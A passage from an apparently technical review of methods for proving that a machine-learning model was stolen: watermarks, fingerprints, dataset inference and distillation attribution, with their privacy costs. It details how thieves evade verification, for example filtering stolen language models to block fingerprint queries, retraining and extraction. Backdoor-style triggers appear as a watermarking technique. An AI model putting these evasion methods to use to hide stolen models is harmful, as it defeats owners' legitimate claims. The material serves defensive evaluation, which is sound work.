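They tested only a thief who has the private data. They consider this the hardest case for the thief because both models learn from the same pictures. They argue that someone who extracts the model through queries could use the same trick. A thief who has only copied the weights would need enough data to train a new model from the copy.

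Using more noise in the test didn't expose the thief. Szyller and colleagues ran Blind Walk with between 25 and 200 steps in each direction. At the upper end, the average change was almost ten times as large as the changes the thief had trained against, but the p-values stayed between 0.08 and 0.50 throughout.

A more promising remedy might be to add a second scorer, built from a model that the owner adversarially trains on the private data, and run both scorers on the suspect. Szyller and Asokan's results suggest that a scorer matched to a robust model can still distinguish private pictures from public ones. But they tested the scorer on the model it was built from, and it might do worse on a thief's model. The owner would also have to correct the threshold for running two tests, and the false positives on independent models would remain.

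### Fingerprints that depend on the decision boundary

Adversarial training interferes more with fingerprints made from adversarial examples, whether the owner or the thief uses it. Suppose the owner's model labels a picture "cat" but switches to "dog" when each pixel changes by up to 4/255. The altered picture is a good fingerprint if copies inherit the mistake. If a thief trains the copy to resist changes of up to 10/255, the copy keeps labelling the altered picture "cat" and no longer matches the owner's model. This would explain why adversarially trained copies matched only 15% of the labels in Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint.

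If the owner's model is the robust one, the fingerprint is hard to make because small changes to an input rarely produce a mistake. The owner can allow larger changes, but these also fool more independent models. Duddu and colleagues, citing Lukas and colleagues, report that conferrable examples are ineffective when either model is robust.

Fingerprints such as IPGuard, which use pictures close to the decision boundary, should have a similar weakness. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the training pictures, so a picture that the owner's model barely classifies as "dog" may be well inside the "cat" region of a robust copy. An owner who needs adversarial training would do better with a fingerprint that doesn't depend on small changes to pixels.

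### Memorisation as a common cause

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024), in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, try to explain such results by two properties of a trained model. The first is overfitting, the gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data. The second is memorisation, which they measure for a single training example (x, y) as

Pr[f(x) = y, trained with the example] − Pr[f(x) = y, trained without it],

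where f is the model. If 95% of models trained with a mislabelled picture repeat its label, and 5% of those trained without it do, memorisation is 0.90. A trigger needs a high value. In Szyller and Asokan's CIFAR-10 models it must have been roughly 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87, because a model that had never seen a trigger would match its random label a tenth of the time. Under DP-SGD it fell to about 0.02.

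According to the survey, adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from most training records. It also increases the difference between the model's responses to training records and to other records, which helps dataset inference but also membership inference. Private training moves the boundary closer to most training records and reduces that difference.

This account fits several of the results. Private training should harm watermarks, because they depend on memorisation. Adversarial training should harm fingerprints that need a nearby decision boundary, but it should not stop an owner from using dataset inference on their own robust model.

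Other results fit this account less well. If private training reduces the difference between training records and others, it should weaken dataset inference, but Szyller and Asokan saw no such effect. Radioactive data survived private training because the network could learn a pattern shared by thousands of pictures without memorising any one. The account also doesn't explain why triggers lower robust accuracy, and Duddu, Szyller and Asokan list the effect of watermarks on adversarial examples as unexplored. They call their account a conjecture based on correlations and leave causal tests to later work.

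### Predicting conflicts without training the models

An owner can't easily test every combination of protections. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* proposes a rule called Def\Con, which divides protections by whether they act before, during or after training. If two protections act at different stages, the rule predicts a conflict when the first exploits a weakness that the second removes. For example, it predicts that a watermark will conflict with DP-SGD, because the watermark exploits the network's tendency to memorise odd examples and DP-SGD reduces that tendency. If both act at the same stage, the rule predicts a conflict when the second changes the whole model or dataset and so overrides the first.

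Duddu, Zhang and Asokan compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, under which two protections are compatible only if they act at different stages. On eight combinations from earlier research, Def\Con had a balanced accuracy of 90% and the simpler rule 40%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to conflicting and compatible combinations, so guessing would score 50%. They had used earlier research to design Def\Con, so their 30 new combinations are a fairer test. On these, Def\Con scored 86% and the simpler rule 36%.

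Def\Con correctly predicts that watermarks conflict with adversarial training, but it assumes the cause is that adversarial training suppresses backdoors. In Szyller and Asokan's experiments, the backdoor survived almost intact and the model lost robust accuracy. An owner who checked only whether the watermark still worked would have missed this loss. Def\Con also ignores ordinary accuracy, so a pair of techniques it classes as compatible may still produce a model too inaccurate to use.

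### Would larger models have the same conflicts?

These joint experiments, published between 2022 and 2024, all used small image classifiers. Szyller and Asokan argue that a larger network is unlikely to resolve the conflict between watermarks and adversarial training, because their models had already reached a low training error.

Szyller and Asokan's own accuracy figures leave some room for doubt. In their experiments the watermark alone lowered accuracy by ten points, while Adi and colleagues watermarked a ResNet-18 without a measurable loss on CIFAR-10. Szyller and Asokan used a ResNet-20, which in its standard form has only about 270,000 weights, compared with 11 million in the ResNet-18. Some of the loss may come from differences in training, since radioactive data also lowered accuracy by seven points in their experiments and by only half a point in Tekgul and Asokan's. But memorising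 triggers and resisting adversarial examples both need spare capacity, according to Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, and a larger network might do both with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Using a larger model is less likely to help radioactive data. The signal may disappear because a robust model treats the clean and marked versions of a picture alike. If so, a larger model that resists small changes better should show an even smaller gap between the two versions.

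## Checking what each method reveals about the training data

A hospital that wants to prove a competitor stole its model may have to send patients' scans to that competitor. The protected model may also leak information about those patients to anyone who can query it. A method that avoids one of these risks can still carry the other.

### Who sees the test inputs

With black-box access, the test inputs go to the suspect's computers, where the suspect can keep them. *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) assumes that the suspect sees every query and answer and may block some of them.

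Dataset inference is the riskiest of the four methods for the people in the data. Blind Walk sends the suspect each private record many times, with a little more noise each time, and Szyller and colleagues note that 100 records can take up to 30,000 queries. The first versions have so little noise that the suspect can easily read the original. Half the records in the test are public, so the suspect can look those up and conclude that the rest come from the owner's private training set. If the owner is a cancer hospital, the suspect then knows that these people were cancer patients. Health care and insurance companies must follow strict data protection laws and minimise such disclosures, but in Szyller and colleagues' linear model, revealing fewer records produces more false positives.

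A novelist who tests a closed language model has a similar problem, because the test sends unpublished passages to the company accused of misusing the published ones. The company could then train on the unpublished passages, which would make them useless as unseen text in a later test.

The black-box test for radioactive data sends the suspect's model each marked picture together with its clean original. This does little harm to a photographer whose marked pictures are already online, but an owner who never released the data discloses real records. Any suspect can also subtract the original from the marked picture to see the mark.

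Watermark tests usually disclose no training data. Poursiami and colleagues, for example, generate synthetic triggers from a secret key and give them random labels. Data taggants use only random noise as test inputs. But some triggers and fingerprints start from real pictures. Thakkar and colleagues altered training pictures to make their triggers, and an IPGuard picture still looks like the photograph it came from. An owner with confidential data should start from public pictures. DAWN's triggers are customers' queries, so the judge may see a customer's confidential inputs.

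If the suspect's weights are public, the judge can run any of these tests on their own computer, and the suspect sees nothing.

### VeriDIP: using the leak as a fingerprint

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *VeriDIP*, replace Blind Walk with ordinary membership inference, which needs only one query per record. The judge guesses whether each record was in the suspect model's training data, for instance from how low the model's loss on it is. The fingerprint is the membership advantage:

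A = share of private records guessed to be training data − share of public records guessed to be training data.

An independent model has no reason to favour the owner's private records, so its A should be close to zero. With n records of each kind, the p-value is

p = 1 − Φ( A√n / √(σ₀² + σ₁²) ),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the guesses in the two groups. Suppose the judge guesses "training data" for 60% of the private records and 50% of the public ones. A is then 0.10, and the owner needs about 265 private records to get a p-value of 0.01. If A falls to 0.05, the owner needs nearly 1,100.

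To expose fewer records, Hu and colleagues select those that the model has memorised most. They train 100 extra models, each on a random half of the data, and compare each record's loss in the models trained with it and without it. They then test the records with the largest ratio between the two losses. The table shows how many private records the owner had to expose for a verdict at the 1% level, first with random records and then with the selected ones. The gap is the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data, in percentage points.

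| Data | Gap | Owner's model | Extracted copy | Distilled copy | Copy trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.7 | 23 → 5 | 87 → 5 | 47 → 5 | 23 → 5 |
| Clothing pictures | 9.3 | 17 → 5 | 75 → 5 | 80 → 5 | 15 → 5 |
| Health (insurance claims) | 1.4 | 250 → 8 | 2,500 → 28 | 2,200 → 125 | 200 → 6 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.8 | 460 → 5 | 800 → 6 | 1,600 → 70 | 430 → 5 |

These figures are for a strong form of membership inference that learns what loss to expect for each record separately. A simpler form, with one rule for all records, failed on all the census models, even with selected records. On the insurance models, it failed with random records, except on the copy trained further, where it needed 3,000 records. With selected records, it needed 81 to 148.

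The model's accuracy gap explains most of this. A model that is almost as accurate on new people as on the people it was trained on gives similar outputs for both groups. To claim ownership of an extracted copy of the insurance model, the owner would have had to reveal the data of 2,500 randomly chosen people, an eighth of the training set.

Selecting records exposes fewer people, but it picks those who had the least privacy to begin with. Models memorise unusual records most, so the owner would probably be sending the suspect the records of patients with rare conditions.

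Five records is also a very small sample. If the judge ranks five private and five public records by how familiar they seem to the model, the private ones will take the top five places by luck once in 252 tests. The lowest possible p-value is therefore about 0.4%, and the result passes the 1% threshold only if the ranking is perfect or has just the fifth and sixth places swapped. Hu and colleagues report p-values as low as 10^−9 with ten records of each kind, but these depend on assuming that the averages are normally distributed. A ranking test with ten of each can't go below about 5 in a million, and reaching one in a million takes at least 12 of each.

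The results for stolen copies are probably optimistic too, because Hu and colleagues gave the thief 40% of the private training data. Someone who distils a model through a public service would normally have none of it. The results for independent models are more encouraging, with p-values of around 0.1 or higher even for models trained on separate data from the same source, a case in which dataset inference wrongly identified an innocent developer's model as stolen. But these p-values are averages rounded to a power of ten, so they don't establish how often the test would give a wrong result.

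### Better privacy leaves less evidence

Anything that makes a model treat training records and other records more alike protects the people in the data and weakens the owner's case. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) suggests, for example, that storing each weight in only four bits reduced the leak somewhat, and that OpenAI's practice of returning probabilities for only the five most likely tokens may also have hindered membership inference. The same limit would hinder a judge who needs exact probabilities.

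With differential privacy, the trade-off can be calculated. The membership advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1, and Hu and colleagues use this bound to calculate the lowest p-value any attack could reach. At ε = 0.1, with ten CIFAR-10 records, that limit is 0.156. At ε = 0.5 it drops to about 10^−14, and they report that VeriDIP still works there.

That second limit is much too generous. Sablayrolles and colleagues point out that a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records. If we ignore δ, it follows that

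share of stolen models the test recognises ≤ e^(kε) × false-positive rate.

With ten records, ε = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of one in a million, the test can identify at most 0.015% of stolen models. Before it could identify all of them at that rate, the owner must reveal at least 13.8/ε records, which is 5 at ε = 3, 28 at ε = 0.5 and 139 at ε = 0.1. A real test will need more. A hospital that gives its patients a stronger privacy guarantee would therefore have to reveal more patients' records to prove ownership.

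The same rule helps explain why radioactive data remained detectable after training with DP-SGD. With 5,000 marked pictures and ε = 3 for each, the guarantee for the whole group is ε = 15,000, which is too large to be a limit in practice.

### Whether the protections make the model leak more

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan found no earlier experiment on whether watermarking a classifier makes membership inference easier. They conjecture that it does, because watermarking resembles poisoning, in which an attacker adds mislabelled records to the training data to make the model leak more. A watermark's mislabelled triggers could likewise complicate the decision boundary and leave unusual records near it more exposed.

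*Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) gives some reason to doubt this. Poisoning made membership inference more successful, but backdoors, the technique behind most trigger sets, had less effect. This may be because poisoning targets the records the attacker wants to expose, while a watermark's triggers are often unrelated to the training data. *Privacy Backdoors*, however, found that tampering with a pre-trained model to expose chosen records also exposed others. But that attacker was trying to cause a leak, unlike the owner of a watermarked model.

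An ordinary trigger set probably has little effect on what a model reveals about its training data, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. An owner with sensitive data can test it by attacking the model, but the attack's average success isn't enough to judge the risk, because it may barely change even when a few people's records become much easier to identify.

Marks in the training data differ because they are meant to make the data's use detectable. *SLIM* (2026), which proposes such a mark for language models, describes data watermarking as a way to make membership inference more reliable. The added risk to individuals should be limited if the mark stays secret and shows only that a model used the dataset, not who is in it.

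There is evidence that watermarking a language model can hide its training data. Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation*, applied green-list watermarks to the outputs of five models. The AUC of membership inference fell by up to 14 percentage points on 256-word passages and by up to 16 across all experiments. The watermark shifts the probabilities these attacks rely on. It also made Llama-30B more than 10^20 times less likely to reproduce a memorised passage word for word.

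The effect is likely to be smaller in practice, for two reasons. Their standard setting multiplied the odds of a green token by about 22,000, so the model would hardly ever write a red one. A weaker watermark should disturb the probabilities less. They also measured the drop on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages on which Maini, Jia and colleagues found that an attack was detecting the age of the text. Part of the 14-point drop may therefore reflect a reduced ability to tell old text from new.

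The protection is also easy to get around. Correcting for the watermark restored some of the attack's accuracy, and anyone with the weights can generate outputs without it. A company that watermarks its outputs may still make it harder for a novelist to show that it trained on their books.

Adversarial training seems to make a model leak more about its training data. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan cite two papers that found membership inference easier against adversarially trained models, which also memorise altered versions of their training records. The risk rises with the size of the model and falls with the amount of training data. A hospital that trains its classifier to resist manipulated scans may therefore make it easier to tell which patients' scans were in the training data.

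Szyller and colleagues seem to disagree, since they write that better robustness leaves less evidence for ownership tests. In their experiment, dataset inference failed when the thief used adversarial training. But a robust model could leak more overall, in a form that a scorer built on an ordinary model misses. They suggest trying membership inference attacks designed for robust models, which might recover the evidence.

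### Keeping the records from the suspect

The most practical protection is to have a judge who has the suspect model's weights run the test privately. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. The owner keeps 1,000 to 5,000 training pictures secret. The judge adds noise to each one, has the suspect model remove it, and measures the error, which tends to be lower for pictures the model learned from. Each picture has its own threshold, which a picture the model did not learn from should pass only once in 1,000 times.

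The owner's CIFAR-10 model passed on 75% of its training pictures. Jiang and colleagues reserve 5,000 pictures for this dataset, but the binomial formula suggests that far fewer would be enough. With 20 pictures, the probability of four passes by luck is about 5 in a billion, and the owner's model should pass on about 15. This holds only if the thresholds are right for the suspect model. Jiang and colleagues fit the thresholds to the owner's model, so a better independent model might pass too often.

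The test failed on a distilled copy, a new model trained on 50,000 pictures generated by the owner's model. The copy passed the test on none of the secret pictures at the reported precision. It had apparently learned to generate similar pictures without retaining a detectable trace of the originals, which is good for privacy but means the owner can't use this test to prove ownership of the copy.

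A judge who has the model's weights needs nothing more from the suspect, but a closed service will hand over its weights only under a court order. The judge also sees the private records, and Hu and colleagues warn that sharing training data with a third party is a risk.

Encryption could hide the records even from a suspect that keeps the weights. The owner encrypts a record, the suspect's service runs its model on the encrypted record, and only the owner can decrypt the answer. As Szyller and colleagues note, the suspect would have to update its software to support this, and an uncooperative suspect can refuse. The suspect could also run the encrypted queries through another, innocent model unless it had to prove which model it used.

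This kind of private computation is also hard to run on large models. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems for it. The largest classifiers the paper mentions have over 100 layers and take billions of operations per picture. A language model with eight billion weights needs roughly 16 billion operations for every token it reads, so a 500-token passage would take about 8 trillion. One of the faster systems, XONN, also requires a network whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. The suspect would have to retrain its model to use XONN, and retraining might destroy the evidence.

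A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) uses one to let a language model's owner prove that a piece of code carries the model's watermark without revealing the watermark. Generating the proof is the slow step, but the owner does it only once and anyone can check it. The suspect doesn't have to cooperate, because the code itself is the evidence. The proof shows that the owner's model wrote the code, but not that the suspect's model is stolen.

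Jandali and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge proofs of model ownership that keep the triggers secret. Proving how a suspect model answers requires its weights, because the proof has to cover the model's calculations. The owner could make the proof alone if the weights were public, but the suspect model's operator would have to make it for a closed service. Such proofs mainly protect the watermark, since triggers usually contain no personal data. They would do more for privacy if they covered dataset inference, where the secret inputs are real records.

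An owner who can get neither the weights nor any cooperation can still set aside a few records that they are willing to disclose. In *Membership Inference via Backdooring* (2022), a data owner marks a small number of their own records and later tests a suspect model for them using only ordinary black-box queries. A hospital could mark the records of patients who have agreed to the disclosure, or invent some patients. *SLIM* aims to make a similar approach work for language models when only a small part of the text is marked.

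The hospital has to choose and mark these records before training, and should expect to use each set against only one hostile suspect, who can keep the records and block them next time. Hu and colleagues say their selected records can be used in any number of tests, but the records are no longer secret after a black-box test. Invented patients with unusual details work much like watermark triggers, so a thief may be able to remove them in the same ways.

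## Testing whether a thief can escape verification

To defeat an ownership test, a thief can alter the stolen weights, extract a new model that may not inherit the owner's mark, or filter inputs and outputs while running the model as a service. A filter can refuse queries that look like a test or change answers that look like evidence. This can hide the mark from the judge even if the model still carries all of it.

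### Measuring evasion against lost usefulness

An escape matters only if the copy is still useful. For a given threshold, the price of escape is the smallest value of

usefulness of the owner's model − usefulness of the copy

among all the attacks that bring the copy below the threshold. Suppose the owner's classifier is 90% accurate and the judge requires 26 matches on 100 triggers. Further training leaves 41 matches and 89% accuracy, heavy pruning leaves 20 matches and 84%, and a third attack leaves 15 matches and 87%. Only the last two escape, and the cheaper one costs three points. A new attack can lower this price but never raise it, so any published figure is an upper limit.

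### Eleven image watermarks, none of them robust

In *SoK: How Robust Is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures, entangled watermarks and DAWN. They surveyed 29 ways of altering, filtering or extracting a model, including some they invented. The owner and the thief could each choose their best settings, knowing the other's options. An attack succeeded if the watermark fell below the threshold and the copy lost at most five points of accuracy.

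None of the eleven watermarks withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the thief could remove any of them and lose less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was three points for the entangled watermark and at most two for the others. Adding a watermark had typically lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by about one point, so the thief often lost little more accuracy than the owner had.

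This result is more damaging because the thresholds were lenient. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues set them so that about one unmarked model in 20 would pass. For the abstract pictures, the thresholds were 15% of triggers on CIFAR-10 and 0.7% on ImageNet. A court would want far fewer false positives, which would require a higher threshold, and a weakened watermark would be even less likely to reach it.

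An attack designed for a particular watermark can succeed where others fail. On CIFAR-10, DAWN withstood every attack except one that the researchers had built for it, which averaged out its deliberately wrong answers. No single attack removed all eleven watermarks on ImageNet, but a combination of two did so on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

The thief did need suitable data. Successful extraction for CIFAR-10 took at least 5,000 unlabelled pictures of the right kind if the thief started from a model trained for another task, and about 20,000 if they trained one from scratch. ImageNet required at least 500,000. With unrelated photographs, almost all the CIFAR-10 watermarks survived, and the thief couldn't produce an accurate copy on ImageNet. Owners with rare data may therefore be better protected than these results suggest. Computing power was no obstacle, since the cheaper form of extraction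 cost about $10 on ImageNet at 2021 prices.

No equally broad retest of newer image watermarks seems to exist. Later designers have paid more attention to what an extracted copy learns. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) points out that whether a watermark survives depends on which of the original model's outputs the copy learns to reproduce and on what the owner can later measure, so a copy can be accurate without inheriting the mark.

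*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) shows the difficulty with models that control robots. One watermark changed the random noise from which the model generates its movements but kept the noise's distribution the same. New models trained to imitate those movements had nothing consistent to learn, so the test could not distinguish them from unmarked models (AUC 0.50 and 0.51). A second watermark produced a repeatable pattern and an AUC of 0.74 to 0.87, which is still too low to support an accusation. A thief could also find a repeatable pattern more easily.

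Geng, Yang and colleagues designed UniReFP, a fingerprint for models that a thief has given a different task. They prepare groups of pictures that the owner's model treats as similar in content and independent models treat as different. The judge then checks whether the suspect model's answers agree within each group. The judge can do this whether the suspect model names objects or outlines them.

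### Ten language-model schemes against a hostile host

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested what happens when a thief hosts a stolen language model and filters it. The thief has the weights and knows the published method, but doesn't know the owner's secret choices and has no other model of the same quality. They measured evasion as the share of the owner's secret queries that no longer produced a match, and usefulness as the model's average score on four benchmarks compared with its score before the attack.

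| Scheme | What the owner looks for | Evasion | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | memorised reply to a strange prompt | 100% | under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | memorised reply to a natural question | 100% | under 6% |
| Perinucleus | unusual but plausible reply | 100% | under 5% |
| ImF | longer memorised reply | 100% | 5–10% |
| FPEdit | short phrase edited into the weights | 100% | about 10% |
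| ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint | reply to an optimised string | 100% | almost none |
| EditMF | invented facts about novels | 94% | almost none |
| Domain watermark (Gloaguen and colleagues) | green tokens in answers on health | 65% | 8% |

Evasion was therefore complete for eight of the ten schemes, but two of those results depend on a strict judge. When the judge accepted the expected reply anywhere in the answer, evasion fell to about 95% for Chain & Hash and 90% for FPEdit.

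Nasery, Contente and colleagues trace these failures to four weaknesses. The first is exact-match checking, where the judge looks for one particular reply. To escape verification, the host only has to stop the model from giving that reply, and most users will hardly notice the slightly different wording.

A model usually assigns much higher probability to a memorised reply than to ordinary text, so the host can interfere only where the probability is suspiciously high. Owners can't solve this by training the model less strongly on the replies, because ordinary further training then erases them more easily.

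Unnatural queries let the host recognise the test before the model answers. ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint use computer-optimised strings that look nothing like a customer's question. A small language model could distinguish RoFL's strings from real chatbot conversations almost perfectly, so the host could refuse to answer them while rarely turning away ordinary users.

The last weakness is that the host could learn part of the green list from texts unrelated to health and then make those tokens less likely. The health watermark should have affected only answers about health, but about 35% of texts written from unrelated prompts also tested positive for it at the 1% significance level.

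The evasion figures are percentages of queries, so an owner could still catch a thief when the figure is high, as the last two schemes in the table show. After the attack on the health watermark, 35 of every 100 answers still passed a test that an unmarked model should pass about once in 100. If the answers were independent, the probability of 35 passes in 100 by luck would be less than 1 in 10^40. Nasery, Contente and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could combine queries in this way, though the host might then notice the subject of the queries and block it. With EditMF, the owner had planted 16 invented facts, so 94% evasion means that one survived. An unrelated model is unlikely to give the planted name for the hero of a novel that doesn't exist, so even one correct answer could be useful evidence if the name is unusual.

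The paper recommends that secret queries look like ordinary ones and that the replies not stand out in the model's probabilities. The check should not depend on exact recall. The fingerprints should be independent of each other, and a thief should not be able to discover them by prompting the model. The paper does not attack white-box tests, and it does not test models that reason at length before answering.

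### Looser matching and false positives

A judge can make escape harder by accepting more kinds of answer. The simplest attack on Instructional Fingerprinting hid every reply when the judge required the answer to start with the exact expected tokens. It hid 80% when the judge compared the text instead, and 38% when the judge accepted a keyword anywhere in the answer. A more elaborate attack hid 87.5% of replies even from the keyword check.

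The drawback is that unrelated models also match more often. The Chain & Hash rule requires two matches on ten questions. If an unrelated model used the expected word somewhere in its answer once in 100 questions, instead of matching once in 1,000, the false-positive rate would rise nearly a hundredfold, from about 4.5 in 100,000 to about 4 in 1,000. Asking each question in four wordings and accepting any success raises the rate further, because the unrelated model gets up to four chances per question.

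Requiring more matches can more than make up for this. With four matches instead of two, the false-positive rate in this example falls to about 2 in a million. If 62% of a stolen model's replies survive the attack, the judge will still recognise it about 96% of the time. If only 12.5% survive, ten questions are too few, but 128 questions would give about 16 matches, which an unrelated model would reach by luck less than once in a trillion tests. The judge needs to measure how often unrelated models match under the looser rule and ask enough questions without alerting the host.

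### Keeping some of the evidence secret

Newer schemes avoid some of these weaknesses. TOPF, by Yang, Liang and colleagues, uses ordinary prompts and compares patterns of token probabilities, so the suspect model doesn't have to repeat particular words. When the researchers made the models' answers more random, older black-box methods performed worse but TOPF's results changed little. A host might disrupt TOPF more by having another model reword every answer, because TOPF calculates its probabilities from the wording.

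*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) spreads the evidence over many natural-looking queries and tests what happens when half of them leak. With enough training, the thief could stop the model from giving any of the leaked replies, but this didn't reliably remove the others. The fingerprint was more resistant when split into eight parts than into four.

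*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how a model's calculations proceed on a set of test inputs. The thief in its test knows everything except which inputs the owner will use. The thief made up a similar set of inputs and used them to train the stolen model to look unrelated to the original. Similarity fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on the thief's inputs, but stayed above the threshold of 0.5 on the owner's. Doubling the strength of the attack on Falcon3-7B hardly reduced the similarity further and seriously harmed the model.

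In both experiments, keeping the test inputs secret protected the owner even though the thief knew the method, so an owner should keep some inputs in reserve. But the schemes' own designers ran these attacks, and Lukas, Jiang and colleagues showed that claims of robustness often fail when others test them.

### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

A company that distils a rival's model will probably train the resulting model further. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful answers more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced better models than either method alone. A thief therefore has a reason to do both, even if it isn't trying to hide the theft.

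The experiments tested defences meant to make a model's answers less useful for distillation, not marks that prove ownership. One defence, antidistillation sampling, distorts the answers so that a model trained on them performs worse. It appeared to work immediately after distillation, but at low and moderate strengths its effect had almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. Summarising the model's reasoning instead of showing it in full failed in a similar way. The experiments with reinforcement learning used mathematics problems and models with at most three billion weights. They don't establish whether ownership marks would also disappear, but they show why testing a mark only after distillation isn't enough.

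*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) found that training on watermarked answers moves a model's weights mostly in the same direction as ordinary training on unmarked answers, with a small extra movement in a direction that depends on the watermark's secret key. A slight change in the weights along this extra direction destroys the signal, but much larger changes along the ordinary direction leave it detectable. Reinforcement learning and other further training mostly move the weights along the ordinary direction, which would explain why the mark survives them.

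Their black-box test estimates the extra movement from the suspect model's answers. The judge gives the answers to a small "probe" model and calculates which changes to the probe's weights would make those answers more likely. The judge does the same for the owner's answers written with the real key, and for answers written with decoy keys that the owner never used in public. After removing the directions that unmarked models have in common, the judge checks which key's changes most resemble the suspect's. The p-value is

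p = (1 + number of decoys that resemble the suspect at least as closely as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1).

With 999 decoys, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000. That may be enough for one suspect, but an owner who tests 1,000 models and wants a total false-positive risk below 1% would need 99,999 decoys, each with its own set of answers.

Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 models on mathematics problems and allowed one false positive in 1,000. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, their test detected 79% of the distilled models, while the older black-box test by Sander and colleagues detected 29%. With three preceding tokens, the detection rates were 45% and 1.3%. An owner may face a trade-off, because a watermark that depends on more tokens should be harder for a thief to learn but is harder to detect in a distilled model.

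Reinforcement learning, pruning and quantization did not prevent detection. Continued training on unmarked text weakened the black-box test, but a judge with access to the weights could still find the mark easily. *Radioactive Feedback* reports that marks passed through numerical scores also remained detectable after continued training, though deliberate attempts to remove them weakened them further.

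Some designers build marks to survive distillation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) starts from the green-list watermark, which distillation weakens. The owner can't know what kind of model a thief will train, so the method uses a substitute model to work out which changes to the answers are likely to carry over to a thief's model.

None of these watermarks can help with answers that a company collected before the owner began watermarking. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. The exchanges in the February accusations and Alibaba's exchanges between May and July took place too early to carry that watermark. For those, Anthropic would need evidence that it didn't have to add to the text in advance, such as writing style.

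Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, test such evidence with a method called SCOUT. It replaces every word with its grammatical type, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five types. The auditor does this for the suspect and for several models that might have been its teacher, then calculates for each candidate

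Z = (suspect's distance from the candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) / spread of those other distances.

If the suspect's distance from DeepSeek's R1 is 0.20, and its distances from the other candidates average 0.35 with a spread of 0.05, R1's Z is −3. The candidate with the lowest Z is the most likely teacher.

LeaFBench left open whether anyone could trace a distilled model back to R1. SCOUT traced all 12 public models it was tested on back to R1, using only their answers. Other groups had made these models from two R1-distilled versions of Qwen, and ten of the 12 had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without seeing more of R1's answers. SCOUT worked with both mathematics and conversation prompts. The evidence is limited because all 12 models came from the same two parent models and R1 was always among the ten candidate sources.

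In a separate experiment on newly distilled models, SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 of 19 models trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never named a wrong one. But with only 19 models in each group, the real false-positive rate could be as high as about 15%.

Later training on another model's answers can hide the original teacher, and closely related candidate teachers are hard to distinguish. Jang and colleagues did not test a thief who deliberately disguises the style. They advise combining SCOUT's result with independent evidence.

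### Running an adaptive test

Before relying on a method, an owner should have people other than its designers try to defeat it. These attackers should know fully how the method works and have the protected model, realistic data and enough computing power, but not the secret keys or test inputs. This is called an adaptive test because the attackers adapt their attack to the method.

The owner should choose the threshold using independent models before testing any attacks, and keep it the same for every attack. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) allows the same small failure rate for missed thefts and false alarms, but an owner should usually set a stricter limit for false alarms.

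The attackers should then try changing the weights, extracting the model and filtering, separately and together, at several strengths. They should include adversarial training, which already defeats dataset inference and some fingerprints. For a language model, the test should continue through reinforcement learning and further training on unmarked text. After each attack, the owner records how much evidence remains and how useful the copy still is. It also makes sense to repeat the test after giving the attackers some of the secret inputs, since a real suspect may have seen them in an earlier dispute.

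Average accuracy can hide serious damage. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues found that some watermarks made a model fail on an entire class, which on ImageNet lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. They recommend checking each class separately. The same check can show whether the thief's copy is as useful as its average accuracy suggests.

The owner should also compare the copy with the best model the thief could have built without stealing. Suppose the owner's model is 90% accurate and escaping verification lowers the copy's accuracy to 85%. If the thief could only have trained an 80% model themselves, they still gain five points by stealing, so the method would do little to deter them. If they could have reached 87%, the theft would be pointless.

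## Counting the cost in training, queries and labour

The total cost of proving ownership is roughly

preparation + versions × training + threshold + suspects × testing.

The owner prepares the evidence, such as a trigger set or a batch of marked pictures, and may have to do some training for every version of the model. The judge sets the threshold, usually once for each kind of task, and then tests each suspect model.

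An owner who makes a new version of the model can sometimes reuse earlier work. The owner can reuse a watermark's triggers but has to train them into any version built from scratch. Marked pictures need no extra work, because any model trained on them can pick up the trace. The owner has to remake a fingerprint based on the model's mistakes, because the new version will make different ones. For dataset inference, the owner keeps the same private data but retrains the scorer, which takes little work.

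### What the owner pays before a dispute

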